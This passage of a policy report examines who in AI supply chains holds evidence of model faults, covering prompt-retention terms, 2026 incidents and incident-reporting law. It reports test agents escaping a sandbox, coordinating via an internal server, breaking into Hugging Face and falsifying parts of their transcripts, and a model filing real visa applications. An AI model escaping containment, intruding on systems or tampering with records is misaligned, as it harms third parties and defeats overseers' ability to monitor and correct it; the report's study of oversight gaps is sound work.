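Legal researchers describe a similar division. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, examined data protection law, the EU's AI Act, and British rules for online platforms and financial services. They argue that developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use them, while users know how they will use the models but not the limitations, so nobody has all the information. Companies may keep a risk to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, but they may also be unaware of it, or it may appear only when their products work together. In the last two cases, the companies have no warning to pass on, so a duty to share information would not help unless someone also had to look for the problem. The study, which Microsoft helped to fund, is a legal argument and does not measure how often any of this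 happens.

In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used existing datasets and companies' product information to sort participants in AI supply chains into six roles, from suppliers of chips and cloud services to the public. They found that users often see little of what happens further up the chain, although large customers can influence their suppliers. They also argue that these chains lack the separable parts and backups that make a failure easy to isolate in other industries. For example, if the software firm used one model to summarise patients' messages and another to manage the calendar, either could have caused the cancellations. This study is also mainly conceptual, and its health-care example is set in three imagined markets.

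*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to map the chain. The researchers started with 36 model developers, searched Google month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract business relationships from the documents they found. They identified about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 documents, or about 4,500 after removing those that appeared only once or twice.

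The map is most complete around the large developers and leaves out private deals, so a small firm's contract with a hospital would probably be missing. Its sources report events such as product launches, partnerships, funding and lawsuits, which help show who supplies whom but reveal much less about what each company learns once a model is in use. If a model turned out to be faulty, nobody could use the map to list all the hospitals that depended on it.

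### The developer's own service

The developer sees the most when the software firm buys access from it directly. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. According to its *Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for at least 30 days. Its staff cannot normally read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can when, for example, an automated system flags possible harm.

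Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this on the grounds that some attacks are visible only when many requests are pooled. For example, someone might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's safeguards. Each version might look harmless by itself.

The same reasoning applies to mistakes. Suppose the model mishandles one in 2,000 requests to move an appointment. A hospital that receives 300 such requests a week would have an error about once every seven weeks, and its staff might blame a colleague or the patient. If 400 similar hospitals used assistants built on the same model, together they would have about 60 errors a week. A developer that served all of them directly would have the evidence in one place.

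The developer would still have to look for the wrongly cancelled scan. These companies keep prompts mainly to catch misuse, and a wrongly cancelled scan breaks no usage policy. An automated search for cyberattacks or fraud would not distinguish the exchange from ordinary office work. The developer might do better by searching for complaints that patients typed into the assistant afterwards. Without such a search, it could hold all the evidence and still give no warning, much as NASA's booster engineers had the temperature data but did not compare it with the damage.

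The developer can also use a single update to correct its model for every customer it serves, whereas AECL had to modify each Therac-25 separately. But a bad update could reach every hospital on the same day.

Google is both the developer and the cloud provider for its Gemini models, so it could see more than a company with only one of these roles. In practice, it limits what it keeps. For most Gemini models, Google Cloud may log prompts for up to 90 days if an automated system detects suspicious activity. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

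### A model sold through a cloud provider

When a cloud provider sells another company's model, what the developer sees depends on the cloud and the model. These were the main terms in late 2026, before any exemptions:

| Model and cloud | Who keeps prompts and outputs | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon keeps all of them for up to 30 days | No content |
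| OpenAI's main models on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon keeps flagged ones for up to 30 days | No content |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft may store samples that show signs of abuse | No content |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic runs the model and processes them | Anthropic's safety team may review flagged content |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google keeps all of them for 30 days, or up to 60 under the contract | Copies in real time, according to Google |
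| OpenAI's flagship models on Google Cloud | Google keeps all of them for up to 30 days | Google's list of models with log sharing does not include them |

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out models through a service called Bedrock. Anthropic requires human review for use of its Fable models there, but according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does the reviewing and does not share customers' content with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore relies on AWS to watch for conduct that worries Anthropic, which is a form of information dependency. The published terms don't specify whether AWS may tell Anthropic what its reviewers conclude. For some other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing. If the hospital's assistant used Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, the software firm's logs would be the only full record of the exchange.

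The terms can also change quickly. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, customers on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), developers had never received such data from Bedrock before, and security teams had no advance notice. AWS logged changes to the sharing setting separately from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a customer's security software could easily miss them. AWS has kept the old setting but no longer sends content to developers.

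Microsoft's terms differ by developer. OpenAI cannot see the prompts that customers send to its models on Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent of Bedrock. Microsoft looks for abuse itself, and authorised employees may read flagged samples. With Claude, Microsoft provides the computers, while Anthropic operates the model and processes the data. InfoQ (2026) reports that flagged content can go to Anthropic's safety team even if the customer chooses the version hosted on Microsoft's cloud. The software firm's choice of model would therefore also determine whether the developer could see the patient's messages, even with the same cloud provider.

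According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, Microsoft does not share prompts with the developers of other models in an older version of Foundry, but it may give them a customer's contact details and usage volume. A developer could learn from this that the software firm was a heavy user, but not that the firm's customers were hospitals. The developer could at least warn the firm about a fault, since Microsoft shares the details so that developers can contact customers.

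Google's arrangement is hard to establish from the companies' documents. Google requires Fable 5 customers to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, and Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses* says Anthropic receives it in real time. But Anthropic's help page says the data stays in Google's cloud. Google's list of models with this kind of sharing includes Fable 5 but not the later 5.1 or 5.2, so those may work differently. The storage period is also unclear, because Google's documentation gives 30 days while the contract, Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, allows 60. A hospital would have to ask both companies who holds its patients' messages and for how long.

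### When nobody keeps the prompts

Many customers want neither the cloud provider nor the developer to store their data, and some can get a contract with zero data retention. Under such a contract, OpenAI leaves the customer's prompts and responses out of its abuse monitoring logs, except for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for review. It can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for a specific model, with notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

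Even with zero retention, Anthropic runs automated checks on each request as it arrives. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says Google still records billing and operational data, such as the amount of text processed. But nobody outside the software firm could later find out why the assistant had cancelled a scan, or check whether it had made the same mistake elsewhere. If the firm kept no logs either, only the booking system's record would remain, and it might show just that the scan was cancelled.

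Customers have good reasons to accept this. A list of appointments can reveal that someone has cancer or is seeing a psychiatrist, and every company that stores the list adds another place it could leak from. After the change at Bedrock in June, one user with health data pointed out that they could not legally share that data without a special contract. They had one with AWS and asked whether Anthropic would offer one too. Banks and law firms have similar obligations. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see material such as drug-safety reports, so any human reviewer had to be their own employee.

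Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of storage and human review, but warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to reduce this problem by analysing related requests together without letting their staff read them.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was testing with early customers in August. Customers' content stays on computers they control, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only they hold. If automated checks find a problem, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category and severity. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can also keep the data in the customer's cloud account. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, alerts go directly to the customer,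 and Anthropic's staff do not need to review them. Anthropic planned to make it widely available in the autumn of 2026. AWS offers eligible customers zero retention until the end of the year, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

These systems protect privacy better than ordinary retention, but they leave the details of each case with a separate customer. Like the three firms in the earlier example, each customer might reasonably dismiss a single odd alert. OpenAI could notice that one category of alert was becoming more common, but it would need customers to volunteer the content to find out why. The systems may also miss the hospital's problem. Anthropic's examples of what it looks for include attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen passwords. OpenAI does mention models that keep acting after someone has told them to stop, which is closer to an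 assistant that cancels too much.

Privacy is a much weaker reason for not reporting the fault itself. The software firm could tell the developer which version of the model it was using, what kind of request went wrong and how often, without identifying a patient or even the hospital. The developer could then try to reproduce the mistake with invented appointments.

### A model the deployer runs itself

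Some developers publish models for anyone to download. If the software firm ran one on its own computers, the developer would receive no prompts and might not know that the firm existed. Microsoft's terms make whoever downloads a model from its catalogue responsible for how it handles data.

Renting computers from a cloud provider would not necessarily change this. Microsoft can run a copy of a model on virtual machines reserved for one customer, but the customer manages them. On Bedrock, AWS keeps flagged traffic for most of OpenAI's models, but not for the open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

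This arrangement gives the hospital the most privacy and the developer the least information. The developer also can't correct the fault directly. It can publish a better version or a warning, but each deployer has to notice it and act, and the developer may have no list of deployers to contact. The hospital would be worse off than a Therac-25 clinic was, because AECL could at least write to all its customers. However, the software firm would have full control of the model and its logs, so it could investigate thoroughly if it had the expertise.

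### How AI compares with the older cases

The most important similarity is that the company with the test results is usually not the one that sees the harm. Boeing knew what had happened when a test pilot took ten seconds to react, while airlines knew how their own crews flew. The software firm and the developer could also repeat the argument between BP and Halliburton. The firm might say it relied on the developer to point out the model's weaknesses, and the developer might say the firm should have checked whether the model was suitable for hospitals.

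A cloud provider's reviewers are in a similar position to the mudlogger on the Deepwater Horizon. They could see a request to cancel five appointments, but not whether the patient had phoned the hospital to ask for this.

AI differs most in how much a developer that serves its own model could learn. AECL had to wait for hospitals to call and depended on their staff to remember what they had typed, while a developer may already have the exact words from thousands of customers. But AECL's first three reports showed that having the evidence in one place is not enough if nobody has the job of comparing it.

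An AI developer also knows less than AECL did about how people use its product. AECL built a machine for one purpose and could anticipate most of the ways it might hurt someone. A single language model might schedule scans, write software and answer a bank's customers. The developer cannot test for every use, so it depends more on deployers to tell it what went wrong.

Many of the gaps in what AI companies can see are also deliberate. Companies openly negotiate contracts that stop a developer from reading prompts, whereas nobody at NASA set out to keep the engineers in Utah from knowing what people in Florida thought. This is still structural secrecy because the contracts are meant to protect customers' data, not to hide a danger. It would become concealment if the developer knew its model cleared calendars and kept this from a firm it knew was using the model for hospital appointments.

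Most stored prompts are kept for at most 30 days, so the records of a mistake can be deleted before the mistake is discovered, a further problem that the older cases did not have. If the assistant cancels a scan due next week, the patient will probably complain in time for someone to examine the logs. If it cancels a check-up due in six months, the cloud provider and the developer will probably have deleted their copies before anyone notices.

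## Who held which evidence in two AI incidents of 2026

Keeping records for longer helps only if somebody reads them. In two incidents in 2026, AI developers testing their own models had detailed records of what the models did, but took weeks or months to discover that the models had affected other organisations.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision.) In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had filled in forms on real government websites during tests. One model had sent the US State Department 20 visa applications.

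### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

A technical report by OpenAI is the main source for events inside the company. The earliest sign in its list of events is a file that an agent left on an internal server on 20 April, although its narrative begins on 8 May. Agents in training were soon using the server to leave messages for one another. By 26 May some had reached the internet through it, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the unauthorised internet access.

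In June the company was also testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full ability. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

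The activity continued until it overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day, found that someone had gained administrator control of the server, and took it offline. OpenAI replaced it with a rebuilt version that had tighter restrictions. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops the server's software. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

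| Date in 2026 | What people learned | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was exchanging messages, and agents had reached the internet | A team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A hacking test had caused suspicious network activity | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | Someone had taken control of an internal server | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 6 July | The server's software had a flaw | OpenAI and JFrog |
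| By 16 July | Unidentified AI agents had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, law enforcement and the public |
| 19 July | Agents in a hacking test had behaved unexpectedly again | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies' records matched | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI's agents were involved | The public |

### Two investigations of one break-in

OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, is less exact, describing an intruder who moved through several internal systems "over a weekend" and was detected "earlier this week". The two accounts are compatible if Hugging Face noticed the intruder on Monday 13 July or soon afterwards. The company also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it could have reacted faster that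 weekend.

Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events from the attack. It could tell that AI agents were responsible and that their software looked like a tool for security research. It did not know which model the agents used, and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available model without safeguards. Neither was right, because the agents ran mainly on an unreleased model that OpenAI used for research.

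Other AI companies also received some of the evidence without recognising it. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial models from companies it did not name. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because they could not distinguish a victim investigating an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then used an open model on its own computers, which kept the stolen credentials in its logs private but also meant that no outside AI company saw the rest of the evidence.

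On 17 July, the day after the public notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies had most of the evidence, but the people at OpenAI who asked may not have known about the trouble with the hacking tests.

Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down the hacking tests. At first it saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day, responders examined files that the agents had stored with an outside company and found Hugging Face credentials among them. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, it confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

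The two companies had the same credentials, server name and account in their records, so a single comparison was almost conclusive, whereas the three firms in the earlier example had to weigh several weak signals. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the server name. If it had the name by 17 July, the companies might have made the connection that day by asking each other a slightly different question.

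This would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have helped OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in another test used material left over from the earlier activity to break further into OpenAI's own systems. If the company had identified its agents two days earlier, it would probably have stopped the tests before this happened.

### What JFrog, Modal and law enforcement had

JFrog learned of a flaw in its software five days before the break-in. It needed to know this to fix the flaw, but it had no reason to warn Hugging Face, because nobody had yet identified Hugging Face as a target.

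Modal, a cloud company, rented computers to a customer whose program the agents misused from 9 July. According to OpenAI, Modal has confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way." That statement covers Modal's own systems and does not rule out serious misuse of a customer's program. Modal's records might have shown that the program was unusually busy, but probably not why. An outside company, which OpenAI does not name, stored the agents' files and was in a similar position. The files were in an ordinary user's account, and OpenAI found no sign of damage to the company's own systems.

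Hugging Face had told law enforcement agencies about the break-in by 16 July. It could describe the attack thoroughly but could not say who was behind it. OpenAI had not yet connected its agents with the attack, so it could not have helped the agencies either, and reporting the break-in to them did not bring the evidence together.

### METR's access to the records

OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents left most of this material on OpenAI's own server, so the company had a written record of the attack while it was happening. Staff could hardly have read more than 13,000 messages a day,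 but an automated check might have caught some of them. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for its commercial products would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

METR's own access was limited. Two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data after METR pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 very long transcripts. Each person would have had to read about 70 a day to cover them all, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

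OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale, and the data did not include all of their activity. The Therac-25 also recorded false doses, but by accident, whereas the agents had worked out how to change the evidence about themselves.

OpenAI set 26 June to 13 July as the period for METR to examine, and almost all the transcripts METR reviewed were from 7 July or later. The events in May and OpenAI's own investigation were outside METR's remit. METR is therefore a good source on what the agents did, but not on who at OpenAI knew about it. It also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, which it had not seen before publication.

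METR depended on OpenAI in other ways. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, the deletions did not affect anything important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced some decisions about drafting and deletions, but it stands by its findings. This is another case of Vaughan's information dependency, in which METR needed the company's goodwill as well as its records.

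Anthropic later offered METR better terms for a study of Anthropic's own security incidents. According to Anthropic, METR would have eight weeks, with an option to extend, and could read transcripts from outside the incident period. Anthropic's employees could also share confidential information with METR. Similar access would have made OpenAI's account of May and June easier to check.

### Where the warnings stopped at OpenAI

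Someone at OpenAI had the first warning by late May, but it did not reach everyone who needed it. On-call staff identified the message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI said it was still "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" even after the July outage. The FAA had a similar problem when its test pilots knew about the stronger MCAS and its engineers did not.

OpenAI says agents can misbehave in ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising the problem may take experts from several teams. That would be structural secrecy within one company. The explanation is convenient for OpenAI but plausible, and the company's planned changes are consistent with it. OpenAI is specifying which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test.

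Structural secrecy does not explain the decision on 27 June well, because the alert reached people who had time to investigate it. They found the right test and saw what the agents were doing, but misjudged how serious it was. The decision to restart the tests on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then responders had also found that someone had taken over the server. They had fixed the immediate fault, much as NASA's engineers repaired each problem with the shuttle's boosters before the next flight. Two episodes in nine days are too few to call this normalization of deviance.

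The hindsight objection is partly right, because OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents and had found nothing by 7 July that clearly pointed to an attack on another company. But the on-call staff did not need to foresee what would happen to Hugging Face to notice that agents meant to be isolated from one another were communicating. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

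Nobody warned Hugging Face before the break-in. From 8 July the agents were posting requests for material held there, but apparently nobody at OpenAI was reading the messages. OpenAI held all of this evidence, so the cause was poor monitoring rather than a gap between organisations.

The gap between the two companies mattered only after the attack. For about a week, Hugging Face did not know whom to ask and OpenAI had not realised that it had anything to tell, which is a clear case of structural secrecy. Inattention may have prolonged it, because the notice of 16 July, which described hacking by AI agents, reached OpenAI after it had twice investigated its own agents for something similar in the previous three weeks.

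There is no good evidence of concealment. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection the day it discovered it, and told the public a day later. But nearly all the evidence for this comes from OpenAI, and METR was not there to investigate how the company had responded.

### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic's case involved less harm and a longer delay. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said one of the company's test models had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the department's public website. The department had not processed any of them, and its systems were not compromised.

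Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, adds that the applications were incomplete. The model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form, but it went to the real site after the practice page failed to load or the model closed it. These details come from a small news site and are less certain than the official's account.

Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, told the State Department on 8 October and published its own account the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sending a sensitive form to a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes their effects as minimal. It does not name the organisations involved, partly because they asked not to be named and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic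 says it notified every government agency affected.

The State Department had the applications, but an incomplete form from a model probably looks much like one that a person abandoned. Only Anthropic had the transcripts that showed where the forms came from. Police in Philadelphia were in the same position when another Anthropic model sent them a false tip about a murder on 18 July.

No warning existed until September because nobody had recognised the problem in the transcripts. A review of these transcripts eventually revealed the pattern, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic could have found the first application without the State Department's help, so this was poor monitoring inside one company. If Anthropic had found it before August, it could have prevented the other 19 applications.

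By August, Anthropic had good reason to look for weaknesses in its tests. Its paper *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the company to investigate them. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the way each test environment was set up, and it paused its cybersecurity tests while it added more protection. The visa test had a similar weakness, yet the model kept filing applications. As with Transocean's lesson from the North Sea, the lesson from the cybersecurity tests seems not to have reached the visa test in time. If separate teams ran the tests, the company's structure may be part of the reason.

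Anthropic took at least a week to tell the State Department after finding the applications. The company may have spent this time checking what had happened, and the delay seems to have done no harm. The delay is hard to call concealment, since Anthropic reported the incident itself.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are a better example of a gap between organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Before the Macondo blowout, BP and Transocean had similarly failed to settle who would decide how to run the pressure test. Anthropic now has processes to check that a test environment is sealed where it should be.

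Anthropic's investigation also shows that a company can warn its competitors through public disclosure. Anthropic announced its first findings nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two companies did not need a private channel or a data-sharing agreement to pass on the warning.

### Tests compared with customers' use

Both incidents arose from developers' use of their own models rather than from a customer's deployment, so the developers had the instructions, the outputs and most of the logs in one place. The two cases are therefore weak evidence about how well a developer, a deployer and a cloud provider pass warnings to one another. The main failures were unsurprisingly internal, because few other organisations could have held any of the evidence.

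Short retention periods could also make a customer's incident harder to trace. About four months passed between the first visa application and its discovery. A developer or cloud provider that kept prompts for only 30 days would have deleted them by then.

These cases are also unlikely to be typical of AI incidents. Hugging Face had the skill to detect and reconstruct a complicated attack, and both developers searched their records and published what they found. A smaller company might never have noticed the break-in, and a less curious developer might never have reread its transcripts, so these two cases cannot show how many incidents have gone unnoticed.

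## Whether AI reporting duties would bring the evidence together

The European Union and California require AI developers to report incidents, and New York will do so from the beginning of 2027. These laws should reveal some incidents that would otherwise stay hidden. But all three rely mainly on the developer, as American law once relied on the makers of medical devices, and most of the duties begin only after serious harm.

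### Who must report what

The EU's AI Act treats models separately from the products that companies build with them. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers of these models must report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026.

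Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must report incidents. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadline starts once the provider knows about the incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. The provider can send an incomplete report first. A deployer, the Act's term for whoever uses the system, must tell the provider about an incident immediately, according to the compliance guide Agent Liability EU.

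The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Under the Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident is serious only if it results in death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

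California's SB 53 uses a narrower category, the "critical safety incident". The bill's text, as republished by the law firm Sidley, includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Losing control of a model or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts if someone is hurt or killed. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

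| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, largest models | Developer | AI Office | Without undue delay |
| EU, high-risk systems (from 2027 or 2028) | Provider | National authorities | 15 days, or less for deaths and disrupted infrastructure |
| EU, high-risk systems (from 2027 or 2028) | Deployer | Provider first, then authorities | Immediately |
| California | Developer of a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
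| California, imminent danger to life | Developer of a frontier model | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York (from 2027) | Developer of a frontier model | The state | 72 hours |

Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say that New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law use essentially the same definition as California's law. They found that no known case of an AI agent breaking out of a test had clearly met that definition. A case that one state's law doesn't cover will therefore probably not be covered by the others.

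The hospital assistant that cancelled a patient's scan would probably not trigger any of these duties. Software that manages appointments is unlikely to count as high-risk in the EU. Even if it did, the mistake would be a serious incident only if the missed scan seriously harmed the patient, and by then the software firm might struggle to show what had caused the harm.

### Washington's voluntary rules

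No general federal law requires American developers to report dangerous model behaviour (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters, 2026). Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. These rules may not require a developer to tell anyone about alarming behaviour it discovers in a test.

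The White House has mostly relied on agreements with companies. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, and committed to several layers of controls and audits. After Anthropic disclosed its visa applications in October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force went further and said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for these disclosures. The demand does not have the force of a statute, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

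The most useful federal document may be a set of voluntary practices from the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if the event affects nobody outside the developer. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The agencies also want developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to alter and investigate root causes before restarting a system.

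Under these definitions, OpenAI's agents had probably caused a control incident by late May, when they reached the internet, and Anthropic's model probably caused one with its first visa application. California's law would have required some injury, or deception linked to a catastrophic risk. The federal definition therefore covers warnings much better, but the company still decides whether to report.

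### Cloud providers and the flow of reports

None of these laws requires a cloud provider to report just because it runs another company's model. Google has reporting duties because it develops Gemini. AWS's reviewers watch for misuse of Anthropic's Fable models, but they do not have to tell a regulator what they find. They could perhaps use California's reporting portal, which also accepts reports from the public. But under the statute, published by Counsel Stack, the state must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's.

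A software firm that builds on someone else's model has slightly better options in the EU. The Act requires the developer to give such firms documentation about the model's capabilities and limitations. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also opened a channel through which these firms can send it reports. If several firms reported the same fault through it, the AI Office could notice a pattern that each had missed. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law should likewise cover the whole supply chain, because developers of downloadable models often cannot observe incidents themselves.

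Regulators have to send little information back to companies. California can pass reports to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the statute does not mention sharing them with other developers or deployers. From January 2027 the state must also give the legislature and governor an annual report that combines the incidents and leaves out names. This report could show that a type of failure was becoming more common. But it would come too late for a company about to run a dangerous test, and may be too general for a hospital to learn from it that its assistant has a known fault.

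The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes a private agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It was unclear how the companies were using the agreement. It is limited to national security and public safety, so it would not cover a calendar fault. It also does not include the hospitals and software firms that most need to know about such a fault.

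### The Hugging Face break-in under these rules

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. His office added that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. No one was hurt, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so the provisions on injury and catastrophe did not apply.

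The provision on deception is harder to dismiss. The law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nevertheless says that the law excludes this kind of test. METR later found that the agents had falsified some of their records. OpenAI could still have argued that the deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and the law lets the developer make that judgement first. The FAA and the FDA had the same problem when Boeing and AECL decided which of their own findings mattered.

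OpenAI did report the break-in to the EU. Under the Commission's non-binding guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. As *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out, OpenAI had also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The break-in was already public, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence, and the Commission could fine a company that broke the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

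Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Fischer and Presta note that it arguably caused none of the four kinds of harm in the Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that other lawyers think the Act's research exemption means the Act does not apply to testing at all.

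The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model for most of the attack, but they also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which seems to have been a commercial model. If a similar attack involved only unreleased models, the developer would have a stronger argument that the Act did not apply. This would leave a gap in the Act's coverage of internal tests, where both 2026 incidents began and where developers are likely to run their most capable models first.

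The EU's power to request information partly makes up for its weakness on thresholds. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and requested more information. It asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. California's attorney general has also asked questions as part of an investigation, but no one was required to file a report that would have prompted it.

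A lower threshold might have helped while the attack was under way. If California's law had covered the message board that OpenAI's staff found on 27 June, they would have had to report it by 12 July, in the middle of the break-in. New York's deadline would have been 30 June. The report could not have named Hugging Face as a target, because OpenAI's staff did not know it was one. But a government office with the report could have compared it with what Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July, and might have connected the two before the agents broke further into OpenAI's systems on 19 July. This assumes that staff who saw no need to stop the test would have thought the message board worth reporting.

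California's deadline also runs from the day a company discovers an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents has none to report. Anthropic took about four months to notice its first visa application. It then told the State Department soon enough to probably have met a 15-day deadline, though not a 72-hour one.

### What companies have disclosed so far

Nobody outside the state government can tell how many reports California has received, because they are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying. If companies have filed no reports, it could be because no incident met the threshold, because they missed incidents that did, or because they withheld them.

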